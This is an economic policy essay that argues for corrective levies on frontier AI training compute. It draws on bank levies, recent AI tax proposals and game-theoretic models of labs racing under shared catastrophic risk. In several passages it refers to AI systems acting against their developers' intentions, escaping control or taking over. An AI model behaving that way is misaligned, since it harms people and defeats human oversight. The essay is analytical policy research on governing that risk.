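# Risk-based levies on frontier AI training as corrective taxes

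## What a risk-based levy on AI training would be

A risk-based levy on AI training is a tax that a government would charge on the computing used to build the most capable AI models, at a rate meant to reflect the chance that building them leads to a catastrophe. People might lose control of an AI system, or somebody might use one to make, for example, a biological weapon. Most of the people harmed would have no say in what a developer trains and no share in the sales. Economists call such a cost an externality, and a tax is one of their standard remedies. As of December 2026, no government appears to charge such a levy, so the case for one has to rely on evidence from other taxes, on economic models and, for the size of the risk, on judgement.

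### The training run and its price

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Thousands of specialised chips, mostly GPUs (graphics processing units), process huge quantities of text, images and code. After each batch, the software adjusts the numbers to improve the model's predictions slightly. For the largest models, this takes weeks or months. The company can then run the finished model for customers, which is called inference. The levy would fall on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

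Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP, as Our World in Data explains, is a single calculation such as an addition, and "compute" usually means a total of these. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year since 2023. A tax set as a percentage of spending would therefore take less and less from a run of the same size, while a fixed tax per FLOP would keep taking the same amount. FLOP also roughly track what a regulator would worry about, since more compute has consistently gone with better models.

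Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what a frontier run costs in 2026, but outside estimates agree on the order of magnitude. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's data up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, also gives hundreds of millions for this year's programmes and projects $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027, though it appears to rely on a consultancy's forecast. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) puts this year's frontier runs near 3×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute is growing fivefold a year and training costs 3.5-fold. On those trends, a developer now at 3×10^26 FLOP would reach 10^27 in about nine months, at a cost of roughly a billion dollars.

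The example here is a stylised run of 10^27 FLOP whose compute costs $1 billion. Epoch AI's formula for converting FLOP into dollars can be used to check whether those two figures are consistent. It divides the FLOP by what one chip delivers in an hour (its peak speed times the share of that speed it achieves in practice), then multiplies by the hourly price of a chip. Epoch AI uses a peak speed of 9.89×10^14 FLOP a second. If the chips achieve 40 percent of that, the run takes about 700 million chip-hours, or 200,000 chips running for nearly five months. That would cost $1.05 billion at $1.50 a chip-hour and about $1.75 billion at $2.50. The utilisation and prices are round assumptions, and newer chips would need fewer hours, so $1 billion is a reasonable but imprecise figure.

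The run consists of 100 blocks of 10^25 FLOP, each costing the developer $10 million. A levy of $1 million per block raises $100 million and adds 10 percent to the cost of the run.

A levy of 10 percent of a training run's cost would be a much smaller share of the developer's total spending. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that only about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion research and development spending had gone on final training runs, as CIO's *Final training of AI models is a fraction of their total cost* (2026) reported. Most of the rest went on scaling, basic research and generating artificial training data. Budgets have since grown a great deal. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. The $100 million levy would be about a quarter of one percent of that annual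 figure. It is unclear whether a charge of this size would change developers' plans, and the answer depends heavily on whether the tax covers experiments as well as the final run.

### How a corrective tax works

In 1920, the economist Arthur Pigou argued for taxing externalities, and industrial smoke was one of his examples, according to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), a survey from Carnegie Mellon University. A tax based on this reasoning is called corrective, or Pigouvian.

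Suppose a paint factory can sell its first batch of the day for $100, the second for $85, and further batches for $70, $55, $45 and $30, because the keenest customers buy first. Each batch costs the factory $40 to make, which is the private cost. The smoke from each batch also does $25 of damage to the neighbours, which the factory doesn't pay for. This is the external cost. Without a tax, the owner makes five batches, because the fifth still sells for more than $40. But each batch costs $65 counting the damage to the neighbours, and the fourth and fifth sell for less than that. A tax of $25 a batch raises the owner's cost to $65, so the owner stops at three.

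| Tax per batch | Batches made | Sales value | Factory's cost | Smoke damage | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5 | $355 | $200 | $125 | $30 |
| $10 | 4 | $310 | $160 | $100 | $50 |
| $25 | 3 | $255 | $120 | $75 | $60 |
| $50 | 1 | $100 | $40 | $25 | $35 |

The table has no column for the tax payment because the payment only moves money from the factory to the government. The tax works by reducing the number of batches. Some smoke remains even at the best tax rate because the first three batches are worth more than the harm they do.

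The middle rows matter most for AI, because nobody can measure the damage with any confidence. A tax of $10, well under half the right rate, still captures two-thirds of the available improvement. A tax of twice the right rate loses most of it. Above $60 the factory shuts, and everyone is worse off than with no tax at all. These numbers come from an invented demand curve, but in general a corrective tax that is somewhat too low nearly always helps, while one that is far too high can do more harm than the pollution it prevents.

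In the stylised run, a developer who faces no levy keeps adding blocks of compute as long as the next one is worth more than its $10 million cost. A levy of $1 million per block raises that threshold to $11 million. A developer who expects the hundredth block to bring in $10.5 million would add it without the levy but not with it. A block worth $50 million would be added either way.

Unlike the factory's smoke, the harm from training is a probability of damage. If one more block raises the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in ten million, the expected external cost of that block is $1 million, and the corrective levy is also $1 million. But neither the probability nor the cost of the catastrophe is known to within a factor of ten, and risk may not rise smoothly with each block. It could instead jump when a model acquires some dangerous ability.

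A flat charge per block treats two training runs of the same size alike, even if one developer takes much more care than the other. A risk-based levy therefore multiplies the charge by a risk weight, which is lower for the more careful developer. At a weight of 0.6, the developer of the stylised run would owe $60 million, and at 1.5 it would owe $150 million. Without such a weight, the levy would tax only size, giving developers a reason to train less but no reason to train more safely.

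### The nearest precedent

Governments have already tried something similar with banks. A bank levy is an annual tax on parts of a bank's balance sheet. Most existing levies were introduced in the years after the 2008 financial crisis, when taxpayers had paid to rescue banks whose failure threatened everyone else. Many apply to a bank's liabilities, meaning what it owes to depositors, bondholders and short-term lenders. Heavy short-term borrowing can help a bank earn more in good years and make it collapse faster in bad ones, and the levy makes that borrowing more expensive.

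A training levy would have much the same structure as a bank levy. A handful of large firms profit from an activity that carries a small chance of a very large loss, most of which would fall on outsiders, and the government taxes a measurable proxy for the danger. Bank levies are the closest precedent among taxes, and economists have been able to study how banks responded to them. Banks have failed many times, so governments could look at what past failures had cost when they set their rates, and they could rely on audited balance sheets. But there is no such record for AI catastrophes of the relevant kind, and tax authorities have no established practice of auditing FLOP.

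### The AI taxes on the table in 2025 and 2026

Most of the AI taxes that politicians and researchers proposed in these two years address a different worry, that governments will lose the taxes on workers' wages if software replaces those workers. Wenger (2026), in the RAND brief *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, puts taxes on labour at two-thirds of US federal revenue, and other analysts put the share higher. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) reports that companies, US lawmakers and members of Parliament have all floated levies to make up for lost jobs, with little agreement on what to tax.

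The token tax is the most developed of these ideas. A token is the small chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that a language model reads or writes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define the tax as a percentage surcharge on the price of model use, charged at the point of sale. They want only final consumers to pay it, and they propose it to address economic risks, which they think AI safety researchers have neglected in favour of the dangers of capable models. According to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), US Representative Greg Casar and Michigan state senator Mallory McMorrow have both called for a token tax, and McMorrow would spend the proceeds on apprenticeships.

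Other proposals focus on data centres. Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise on the energy they use, and Virginia lawmakers have approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax tied directly to data-centre electricity. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, 2026, would instead require large AI companies to make a one-time transfer of stock to a public fund. The scholars behind the underlying idea, writing for the LPE Project, want the public to gain a say within the companies as well as the money. Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund would use contributions from technology firms to pay for workers, infrastructure and environmental repair.

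These measures would have little effect on the decision to train a larger model. A token tax costs the developer nothing until a customer buys output, so it does not tax training itself. An electricity tax does raise the cost of a training run, but only slightly. In its 2024 study of training costs, Epoch AI found that energy made up 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. At those proportions, a 10 percent tax on power adds at most 0.6 percent to the total. A one-off transfer of shares does not depend on the size of the next run, though public shareholders might vote against that run.

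The longest list of options comes from Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (October 2026) lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation, and five general reforms such as a value-added tax. None of the 34 headings mentions training compute or catastrophic risk. Neither do his stated aims, which are raising revenue, making companies pay their fair share, charging data centres for the costs they impose on communities, discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, and checking power. A few of the options, such as a tax on cloud computing or a tariff on AI chips, would make training more expensive. But they would raise the cost of answering a customer's question in the same way, and nobody proposes to set their rates according to how dangerous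 the chips' use is.

Taxes on FLOP have also been discussed for other reasons. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026), which mainly proposes tradable permits and is concerned with access and the environment, lists a tax on each company's FLOP use as one way to penalise inefficiency. Irwin and colleagues rate both a FLOP tax and their token tax as easy to audit, but they rate the risk to innovation as high for the FLOP tax and low for the token tax. That is a fair objection if the goal is to share the gains from AI. But a tax meant to make developers think harder before a very large run is supposed to slow upstream development somewhat, and the difficulty is slowing it by the right amount.

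Opponents of AI taxes have mostly criticized proposals concerned with jobs, but two of their arguments also apply to a levy on training. Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call that taxing AI would slow it down in America and send it elsewhere. This is a stronger objection to taxing training than to taxing tokens, because a company can train a model in one country and sell it in another. The Tax Foundation warns policymakers against designing taxes for "outlandish AI technology scenarios". A levy against catastrophe is such a tax, so its defenders have to show that the scenario justifies it even though it may never happen.

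### Catastrophic risk as an externality

Within the tax literature, Faivre and Cen come closest to supplying that argument. They ask whether each of eight harms meets the definition of an externality and how it could be measured. The harms are effects on local electricity and water prices, job losses, emissions and hardware waste, misinformation, discrimination, privacy breaches, cyberattacks, and catastrophic risk. They have little doubt that catastrophic risk meets the definition. Private companies collect the gains from frontier development, while everyone else, including people not yet born, bears the risk of an unlikely but enormous loss, which the companies don't take into account when they make decisions about scaling and release.

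The case for a levy weakens when it comes to measurement. Faivre and Cen call the capabilities, the probability and the expected harm all "inherently speculative". Unlike electricity use, which can be metered, catastrophic risk produces no observable damage until it is too late to tax. They suggest that society already bears a cost through fear and the precautions it prompts, whether or not anything goes wrong. That cost is real, but it would be a poor basis for a tax rate, because a frightening news story would raise the rate without making any model more dangerous. Faivre and Cen also point out that developers can gain from making their models sound powerful.

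A speculative estimate of harm does not justify a rate of zero, because assuming no harm is also a guess. Faivre and Cen make the related point that, for corrective taxes in general, a government unsure of the true cost can deliberately set the rate on the low side. The $10 row of the factory table shows why this can work.

Their choice of instrument is harder to follow. For the risks of large models they suggest taxes on windfall or excess profits, which would draw money from the firms that gain most, but they concede that such taxes do not price any particular harm at the margin. A developer deciding whether to use more compute would face the same cost as before. Ramzanali also notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on excess profits would therefore collect nothing for now from three of the main frontier developers, although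 it could reach Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind.

Elsewhere in the same survey, Faivre and Cen argue that a tax belongs close to the customer when harm grows with use. When harm comes from production, such as from "the mere fact that a large model is being trained", they say an excise further upstream may do better. A charge per block of training compute is an excise of that sort. They hold back from it largely because they expect firms to restructure to avoid size thresholds. That objection is strong against a rule that applies only above a single cutoff but weaker against a charge on every block, because a developer who trims one block saves only the tax on that block. However, any exemption for small developers would bring back a cutoff.

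In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, slides for a July 2025 meeting on economic growth, the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates that a society should spend several percent of GDP on average to lower the chance that AI kills everyone, even if people care only about themselves. On the final slide, Jones asks how AI labs could be made to take account of the risk they impose on others, and then, "Should we tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research?"

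A tax on GPUs would differ from a training levy because it would fall on every chip, whether the chip was training a frontier model or serving a chatbot. It would be easier to collect but less closely tied to the risk. Jones's question also combines the tax with funding for safety research, though a tax can discourage dangerous training however the government spends the proceeds, and the government can fund safety research from any tax. The calculations in the slides concern the spending, not the tax rate per chip, which depends on how much danger one more chip adds.

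## The part of the risk that developers do not bear

A corrective tax should charge only for harm that the payer does not already consider, and AI developers do consider some of it. A catastrophe would probably destroy their companies, and their staff and shareholders would suffer along with everyone else. Developers therefore have some reason to be careful even without a levy, and the levy has to supply only the remaining incentive.

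At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind indicated that he would probably advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. The exchange, which opens *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), suggests that each lab would like a slower race but that none will slow down alone. A levy would have to change that, so it matters why the labs go faster than they would like.

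### How the danger builds up

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives the most explicit answer in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper models a "takeoff period" that begins when an AI system can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. During this period, each lab divides its compute among serving customers, capability research (making stronger models) and safety research.

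The danger at any moment is a hazard, meaning the probability per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to a probability of about 11 percent. Gan writes the hazard as

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S)

where F is the capability of the lab's best model, on a scale from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end, Ḟ is how fast F is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge.

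The first term, h(F), is the state hazard, the danger of having a model of that capability in use. The companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) explains that a deployed model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions the longer people use it. The second term is the step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises. A lab that takes a given step in half the time faces twice the monthly step hazard for half as many months, so the total step hazard is the same.

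Safety knowledge, S, reduces both terms. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research at the usual rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard of every later model to 36 percent of what it would have been.

Slowing down therefore has mixed effects. The lab spends more months exposed to each model, but it knows more about safety when it reaches each stronger one. If labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add exposure, and a tax that slowed them would raise the risk of catastrophe. Gan notes in a companion paper that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. The case for a levy on training therefore assumes that developers, or somebody else, will use the extra time well.

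Gan also assumes that there are three labs, that each puts half of its compute into capability research and 5 percent into safety, and that takeoff lasts 18 months at full speed. The baseline probability of catastrophe at that speed, 75 percent, comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also reports a lower case of 25 percent, the probability that the forecasting team Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Both probabilities are judgements, and Gan presents the results as scenarios.

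### Two reasons to go too fast

If no catastrophe happens, each of Gan's three labs ends the takeoff as a valuable company, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as one of these companies. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are level. A catastrophe at any one lab wipes out all three labs.

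If one lab speeds up and this adds 3 percentage points to the hazard, it loses about 3 percent of its expected value, and each of its two rivals loses about 3 percent of its own. The lab ignores the rivals' losses, which are two-thirds of the total, but keeps the whole benefit of arriving sooner. Gan calls this the hazard externality.

The contest for the prize gives the labs a separate reason to race. Each of the three gains from a head start, but together they gain nothing by racing, because somebody will win the prize however fast the industry moves.

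Gan asks how large a cut in cumulative hazard a lab would demand in return for waiting one more month. If a single rule set the pace for all three labs, a cut of 0.25 percent would be enough, because receiving the money a month later reduces its value by that much at an interest rate of 3 percent a year. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard would demand three times as much, 0.75 percent. If it could also lose the prize by waiting, it would demand 8.3 percent.

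| What drives the labs | Capability research (share of compute) | Length of takeoff | Catastrophe probability, 75% case | Catastrophe probability, 25% case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both forces (the race) | 50% | 18 months | 75% | 25% |
| Only the prize: each lab counts all the hazard its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% | 8% |
| Only the hazard externality: speed wins no prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% | 10% |
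| Neither: a common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% | 4% |

The research shares and takeoff lengths are for the 75 percent case. The 37-month figure and the middle two figures in the last column follow from Gan's formulas and percentages.

A common rule would lengthen the takeoff from 18 months to 69. In the case where the probability of catastrophe starts at 75 percent, it would also cut that probability by 69 percentage points. Two forces account for this reduction: the contest between labs, and each lab's failure to count all the hazard it adds. The share due to each depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first achieves 63 of the 69 points, or 91 percent. If labs first count all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then achieves only 39 percent of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65 percent.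 The order matters because the forces multiply. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the hazard gives three times as much weight to every private reason for hurrying, including the prize.

In the 25 percent case, the contest accounts for 69 percent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 percent if it comes second, an average of 44 percent. So the less dangerous AI is, the more of the gap comes from the ordinary externality that a tax can fix.

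These percentages also depend on how Gan sets up the contest. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half of their compute on capability research, then sets the contest's strength to produce that share. When the full-speed probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no contest is needed, because impatience and the hazard externality alone push labs past half. Surveys of AI researchers report median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent. Gan reasonably argues that the probability during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates, but that still leaves room for a wide range of views about how much the contest matters.

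### What a tax on the hazard would leave in place

Gan analyses a common limit on research, the immediate publication of all findings, and a voluntary accord on safety audits, but not a tax. However, the second row of the table describes what a perfectly set corrective tax would achieve if a catastrophe harmed only the three labs. Each lab would pay for the danger it imposed on the other two and would keep competing for the prize.

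That tax would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 33 in the first case and from 25 percent to 8 in the second. The remaining risk would be more than five times the level under a common rule in the first case and about twice that level in the second, because each lab would still gain by getting ahead.

Gan's equations can also show how large the charge would have to be. Suppose a lab's expected stake is worth $1 trillion and all three labs are moving at the slow pace of the common rule. If that lab arrives a month sooner, the extra danger costs its two rivals about $1.7 billion in expected value. Its better odds of winning the prize are worth about $25 billion to it, all of it taken from the rivals. A tax of $1.7 billion would cover the added danger but have almost no effect on the lab's decision. Holding the lab to the common pace would take a tax of about $27 billion.

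The tax in the second row works better than a flat charge set at $1.7 billion because it changes with the danger. Saving a month adds far more hazard at racing speed than at the slow pace, so the tax is much higher when labs race and falls as they slow down. The flat charge would leave them near racing speed.

The prize that one lab takes from its rivals is also an external cost, so a full corrective tax in this model would charge for both the prize and the risk that developers do not bear. In practice, the charge for the prize should be less than $25 billion, because customers would benefit from getting better AI sooner, and Gan's model leaves customers out.

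Gan also leaves out everyone outside the labs whom a catastrophe would harm. The common rule in the table maximises the labs' joint payoff, so 69 months is the pace that a cartel of three AI companies would choose. The rest of the world might want a slower one. Counting those people makes the external cost much larger, and a tax that covered it could outweigh the prize. In Gan's equations, this would happen if the total loss were about 33 times one lab's stake. For a $1 trillion stake, that is $33 trillion, less than a year of world output. The tax would then slow the labs to the common-rule pace with the contest still running, although an even slower pace would be best at that level of damage.

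A government could also tax the prize itself. Gan models a prize one-third as large, which is equivalent to taxing it at two-thirds. The labs then put 8 percent of their compute into capability research instead of 50, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 49. This gives some support to the windfall taxes that Faivre and Cen suggest, which would also make winning worth less. Such a tax works only if developers believe that the government will still be able to collect from whichever company wins.

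A levy also has to cover all the competing labs. If only one of the three labs in Gan's model slows to the common-rule pace, the others cut their research share only from 50 percent to 35. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this reduction is about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound all three. A government that could tax only one of the leading labs should expect a similarly limited reduction in risk.

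### Catastrophes that hit every lab at once

In other models of the race, the labs' fear of catastrophe is even less useful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players who each decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. The first to deploy takes almost everything. If the system goes wrong, both lose equally, whoever deployed it.

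Each player then reasons that waiting gives no protection, because the rival will deploy and expose both of them to the same danger. Waiting changes only who wins, so the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the comparison. Tan calls the conditions under which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that a worse catastrophe makes this region larger. Smaller, earlier disasters would not slow the players either, because the prize would still be there.

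A charge on whoever deploys does not cancel out, since the player who waits doesn't pay it. In Tan's model, the suicide region disappears if a player who deploys an unsafe system faces private legal liability for the total loss to both players, which is twice the loss to each. Sharing enough of the prize with the loser also removes it. But nobody may be left to enforce legal liability. A levy avoids that problem because the government collects it beforehand.

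Tan's conclusion that danger has no deterrent effect depends on the strong assumption that the rival would deploy anyway, with the same chance of disaster. Danger does have some effect in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, where two firms advance a technology until each decides to stop for good. Each firm weighs the next step's proportional gain in profit against the hazard. If the step raises future profits at a rate of 5 percent and adds a hazard of 3 percent, the firm continues. If the hazard is 6 percent, it would rather stop, provided its rival also stops. *Racing to Ruin* shows that when each firm can immediately see what the other is doing, the technology goes at least as far as a monopolist would take it, and no further than a firm would go if it kept wrongly believing that its rival was about to stop. A charge on each step would lower the gain from continuing, so firms would stop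 earlier.

The outcome is much worse if the firms learn late that a rival has stopped. With long enough delays, both may race forever in equilibrium, which makes disaster certain. A levy that required developers to report their training runs could help if the government published the figures quickly.

In a second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let firms speed up and slow down. Danger arises only when the best AI gets ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. Of the two equilibria they compare, racing and restraint, only racing is possible when the hazard is low, both are possible at intermediate levels, and only restraint is possible when the hazard is high. Firms in this model care only about their own profits. A footnote adds that restraint would be easier to sustain if they took any account of losses to society. A corrective levy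 is one way to make them do so. But because firms' behaviour changes from one regime to another, a levy might have very little effect below a certain size and a large effect above it.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) includes a fee in its model of the AGI race. In this proposal, an intermediary would arrange for labs to share compute and data. Labs that cooperate also progress faster, so the paper sets the fee to collect exactly enough money to cover the additional risk of catastrophe. The labs accept the fee because sharing is worth much more to them than it costs. This fee has a narrower purpose than a training levy because it covers only the extra risk that cooperation creates.

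### Taxes that take resources away

A levy makes speed more expensive, but it also leaves developers with less money, so they may spend less on safety. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. Adding firms shifts spending towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely. Beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

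A bigger budget for every firm always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how many firms are racing. Below the critical number of firms, extra money can make the race safer, because each firm can afford more safety work along with its capability work. Above that number, extra money makes the race more dangerous. On this account, a levy that only reduced the firms' budgets would help when there are many firms and could do harm when there are few. Dziuda concludes that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", and suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them.

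This is a serious problem for a tax on all the chips a developer uses. It is less serious for a levy on training compute that exempts safety research, because such a levy also makes safety cheaper relative to speed. The model's result on budgets doesn't capture this change in relative prices. The levy would still take money from the developer, so the government might need to refund some of it, in an amount that doesn't grow with the size of the training run.

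An older paper, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023), directly models the effect of compute prices on the risk of disaster. Developers buy compute at a common price and split it between performance and safety, and more performance can make safety harder to achieve. In the model, when developers are identical, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if safety gets harder fast enough as performance rises.

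A simple case shows why. Suppose that performance and safety each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them, and that a higher compute price makes a developer halve both amounts. If each 1 percent of extra performance makes safety 2 percent worse, the drop in performance improves safety more than the loss of safety compute reduces it, and the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by about 41 percent. If this safety penalty is only half a percent, halving both amounts worsens the odds by about 16 percent. Developers might not halve both in practice, but the condition on the penalty is the same one that Jensen and colleagues find in equilibrium.

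Nobody knows the size of this penalty for current models. If an AI that is twice as capable is much harder to control, more expensive compute makes the race safer. If more capable models are easier to make safe, perhaps because they can do the safety research themselves, a tax on all compute could backfire. The case for the levy is stronger if the government exempts compute for safety work, though it then has to distinguish safety work from capability work.

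Charging developers different prices can also increase the risk. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can reduce the probability of a disaster to any level the government chooses, because the favoured developer can win easily while being careful. But a subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more worried about safety than its rivals often makes the race more dangerous, by narrowing the gap between them or intensifying their competition. A risk-weighted levy could have the same effect, since it also makes compute cheaper for some developers than for others.

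### Developers who think the risk is small

The analysis so far assumes that developers and the government agree about how dangerous AI is, but even the field's pioneers disagree. Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak openly about the threats, while fellow Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have called such fears overblown.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) ask in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* what taxes can do when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and the government can't observe their beliefs. In their model, a developer can release an AI system to everyone, or first test it on a limited number of users to learn how harmful it is. The system harms people who don't use it, and the harm grows with the number of users.

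One option is to tax the harm after it happens. This gives the right result if the developer and the government have the same beliefs, but an optimistic developer expects a small bill. If the government expects $100 million of harm and the developer expects $10 million, the developer acts as though the tax were $10 million. A developer who is sure that the system is harmless always releases it.

The alternative is for the government to charge in advance, based on its own estimate. The developer then pays $100 million whatever it believes, which removes the main problem but leaves two smaller ones. An optimistic developer still underestimates the share of the harm that it would suffer itself. It also disagrees with the government about what a test is likely to show, and so about how many users the test should involve. Guerreiro and colleagues work out taxes that correct for both, but these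 depend on the developer's private beliefs. If the government asked, developers would try to pay less by pretending to be more pessimistic than they are.

The proposed solution is for the government to limit the size of the test, look at the results, and then approve or refuse a full release. In the model, this gives the best outcome without the government needing to know anyone's beliefs. A single tax rate per licence cannot, because developers with different beliefs choose tests of different sizes at the same rate.

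This is a strong argument against relying on a tax that falls due after a disaster, but a weaker one against a charge per block of compute, which the developer pays beforehand at a rate it cannot negotiate down. In the model, a tax paid in advance leads to the right final decision about release but the wrong amount of testing. A government can address that by requiring tests as well as charging a levy.

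In the model, harm comes from use, so a small test reveals it safely. With a training run, such a test may come too late if the danger begins during training or if the developer can't withdraw a system that has escaped control. For irreversible releases, Guerreiro and colleagues find that the best policy is to allow those whose expected benefits exceed the harm and forbid the rest. Training runs also differ from the model because a levy on them depends on the government's own estimate of the risk, and an optimistic government would set it too low.

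### The first developer and those that follow

All these models leave open whether the harm from a training run is proportional to its size, and an old objection is that it isn't. Sammet and Wale, writing for an AI governance hackathon soon after GPT-4 appeared, proposed a Pigouvian tax on training that would rise with a model's number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the amount of data used to train it. In their example, the tax on a model the size of GPT-3 would be $1 billion, about 200 times what it cost to train.

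A commenter on the proposal pointed out that a thousand cars do a thousand times the harm of one car, so a carbon tax can charge each driver the same rate. AI training is different because the first company to reach a new level of capability exposes the whole world to new dangers, while a company that trains a similar model a year later adds much less danger, even if it uses just as much compute. The commenter suggested taxing only models above some fraction of the state of the art, such as 30 percent, in proportion to how far above it they are.

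A flat charge on FLOP already does part of this. At $1 million per block, the levy on the stylised run of 10^27 FLOP is $100 million. If the largest runs grow fivefold in a year, as Epoch AI's trend implies, the leader a year later will use 5×10^27 FLOP and owe $500 million, while a follower that repeats the older run will owe $100 million. If the commenter's threshold were applied to FLOP, the leader would owe $350 million and the follower nothing.

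Whether the follower should owe nothing depends on where the danger comes from. *Racing to Ruin* formalizes the commenter's view, since only the leader's technology affects the hazard. But Fudenberg and Koh also assume that a rival's progress makes it at least as attractive, proportionally, for the leader to push on, so a follower that catches up can still move the frontier further. In Gan's model, every lab has its own hazard, including the state hazard of keeping a capable model in use. A second lab with such a model therefore adds another source of risk, and it may be less careful than the first. In a version where each lab's hazard stays fixed as others join, the total risk rises with every lab from one to five.

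The first mover's share is therefore uncertain, but it is probably larger than its share of the compute, which is a reason to charge more for runs that go beyond what anyone has done before. A surcharge on going first would also discourage developers from racing for the prize by reducing the value of a head start.

However, the surcharge would make each developer want somebody else to raise the state of the art, since that would lower its own bill. The surcharge is meant to encourage some waiting of this kind, but a developer could instead lower its bill by racing to come a close second. The government would also need to know the size of the largest run at any moment, including the runs behind models that a developer uses internally and has not announced.

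## What to charge for: compute, runs, models or firms

A levy per block of compute taxes a proxy for danger, because nobody can measure the danger itself. The tax base is the quantity that a government taxes. According to Faivre and Cen, the base of a corrective tax must be verifiable from records and must track the harm or its closest measurable proxy. The payer must also be able to reduce the base, because otherwise the tax collects money without changing the payer's behavior.

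Suppose officials can't measure the paint factory's smoke and tax each batch of paint instead. That works until the owner switches to a cheaper solvent that gives off twice as much smoke and still pays the same tax per batch. Officials could ask the owner to estimate the smoke and tax the estimate, but the owner would have a strong incentive to underreport it.

The closest AI equivalent to taxing a factory's smoke is taxing a model's dangerous abilities. A government could test how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon and tax the developer according to the score. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that even ordinary regulation should not depend on such findings yet. Dangerous abilities are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess, and a developer that faces regulation for finding them has a reason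 not to look. A tax would strengthen that reason, since every alarming test result would raise the developer's bill. The remaining options are to tax the inputs to training or the firm itself.

### Chips, chip-hours and FLOP

The tax on GPUs that Jones discussed would be easy to collect, since a few companies sell nearly all the advanced ones, but little of it would fall on training. Collecting $100 million from the stylised run would take about 14 cents on each of its 700 million chip-hours. If a chip works for five years, a sales tax at that rate comes to about $6,300 a chip, or $1.25 billion on the 200,000 chips in the example. The run uses only about 8 percent of the chips' working lives, so the other 92 percent of the tax would fall on serving customers, trying out ideas and researching safety. Once the developer had bought the chips, the tax would give it no reason to make the run smaller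 and use them for something else.

Counting chips is still useful for enforcement. Irwin and colleagues worry that companies will escape a token tax by running models on their own machines, and they point to a proposed international registry of advanced GPUs. The registry would also help a tax authority find undeclared training runs.

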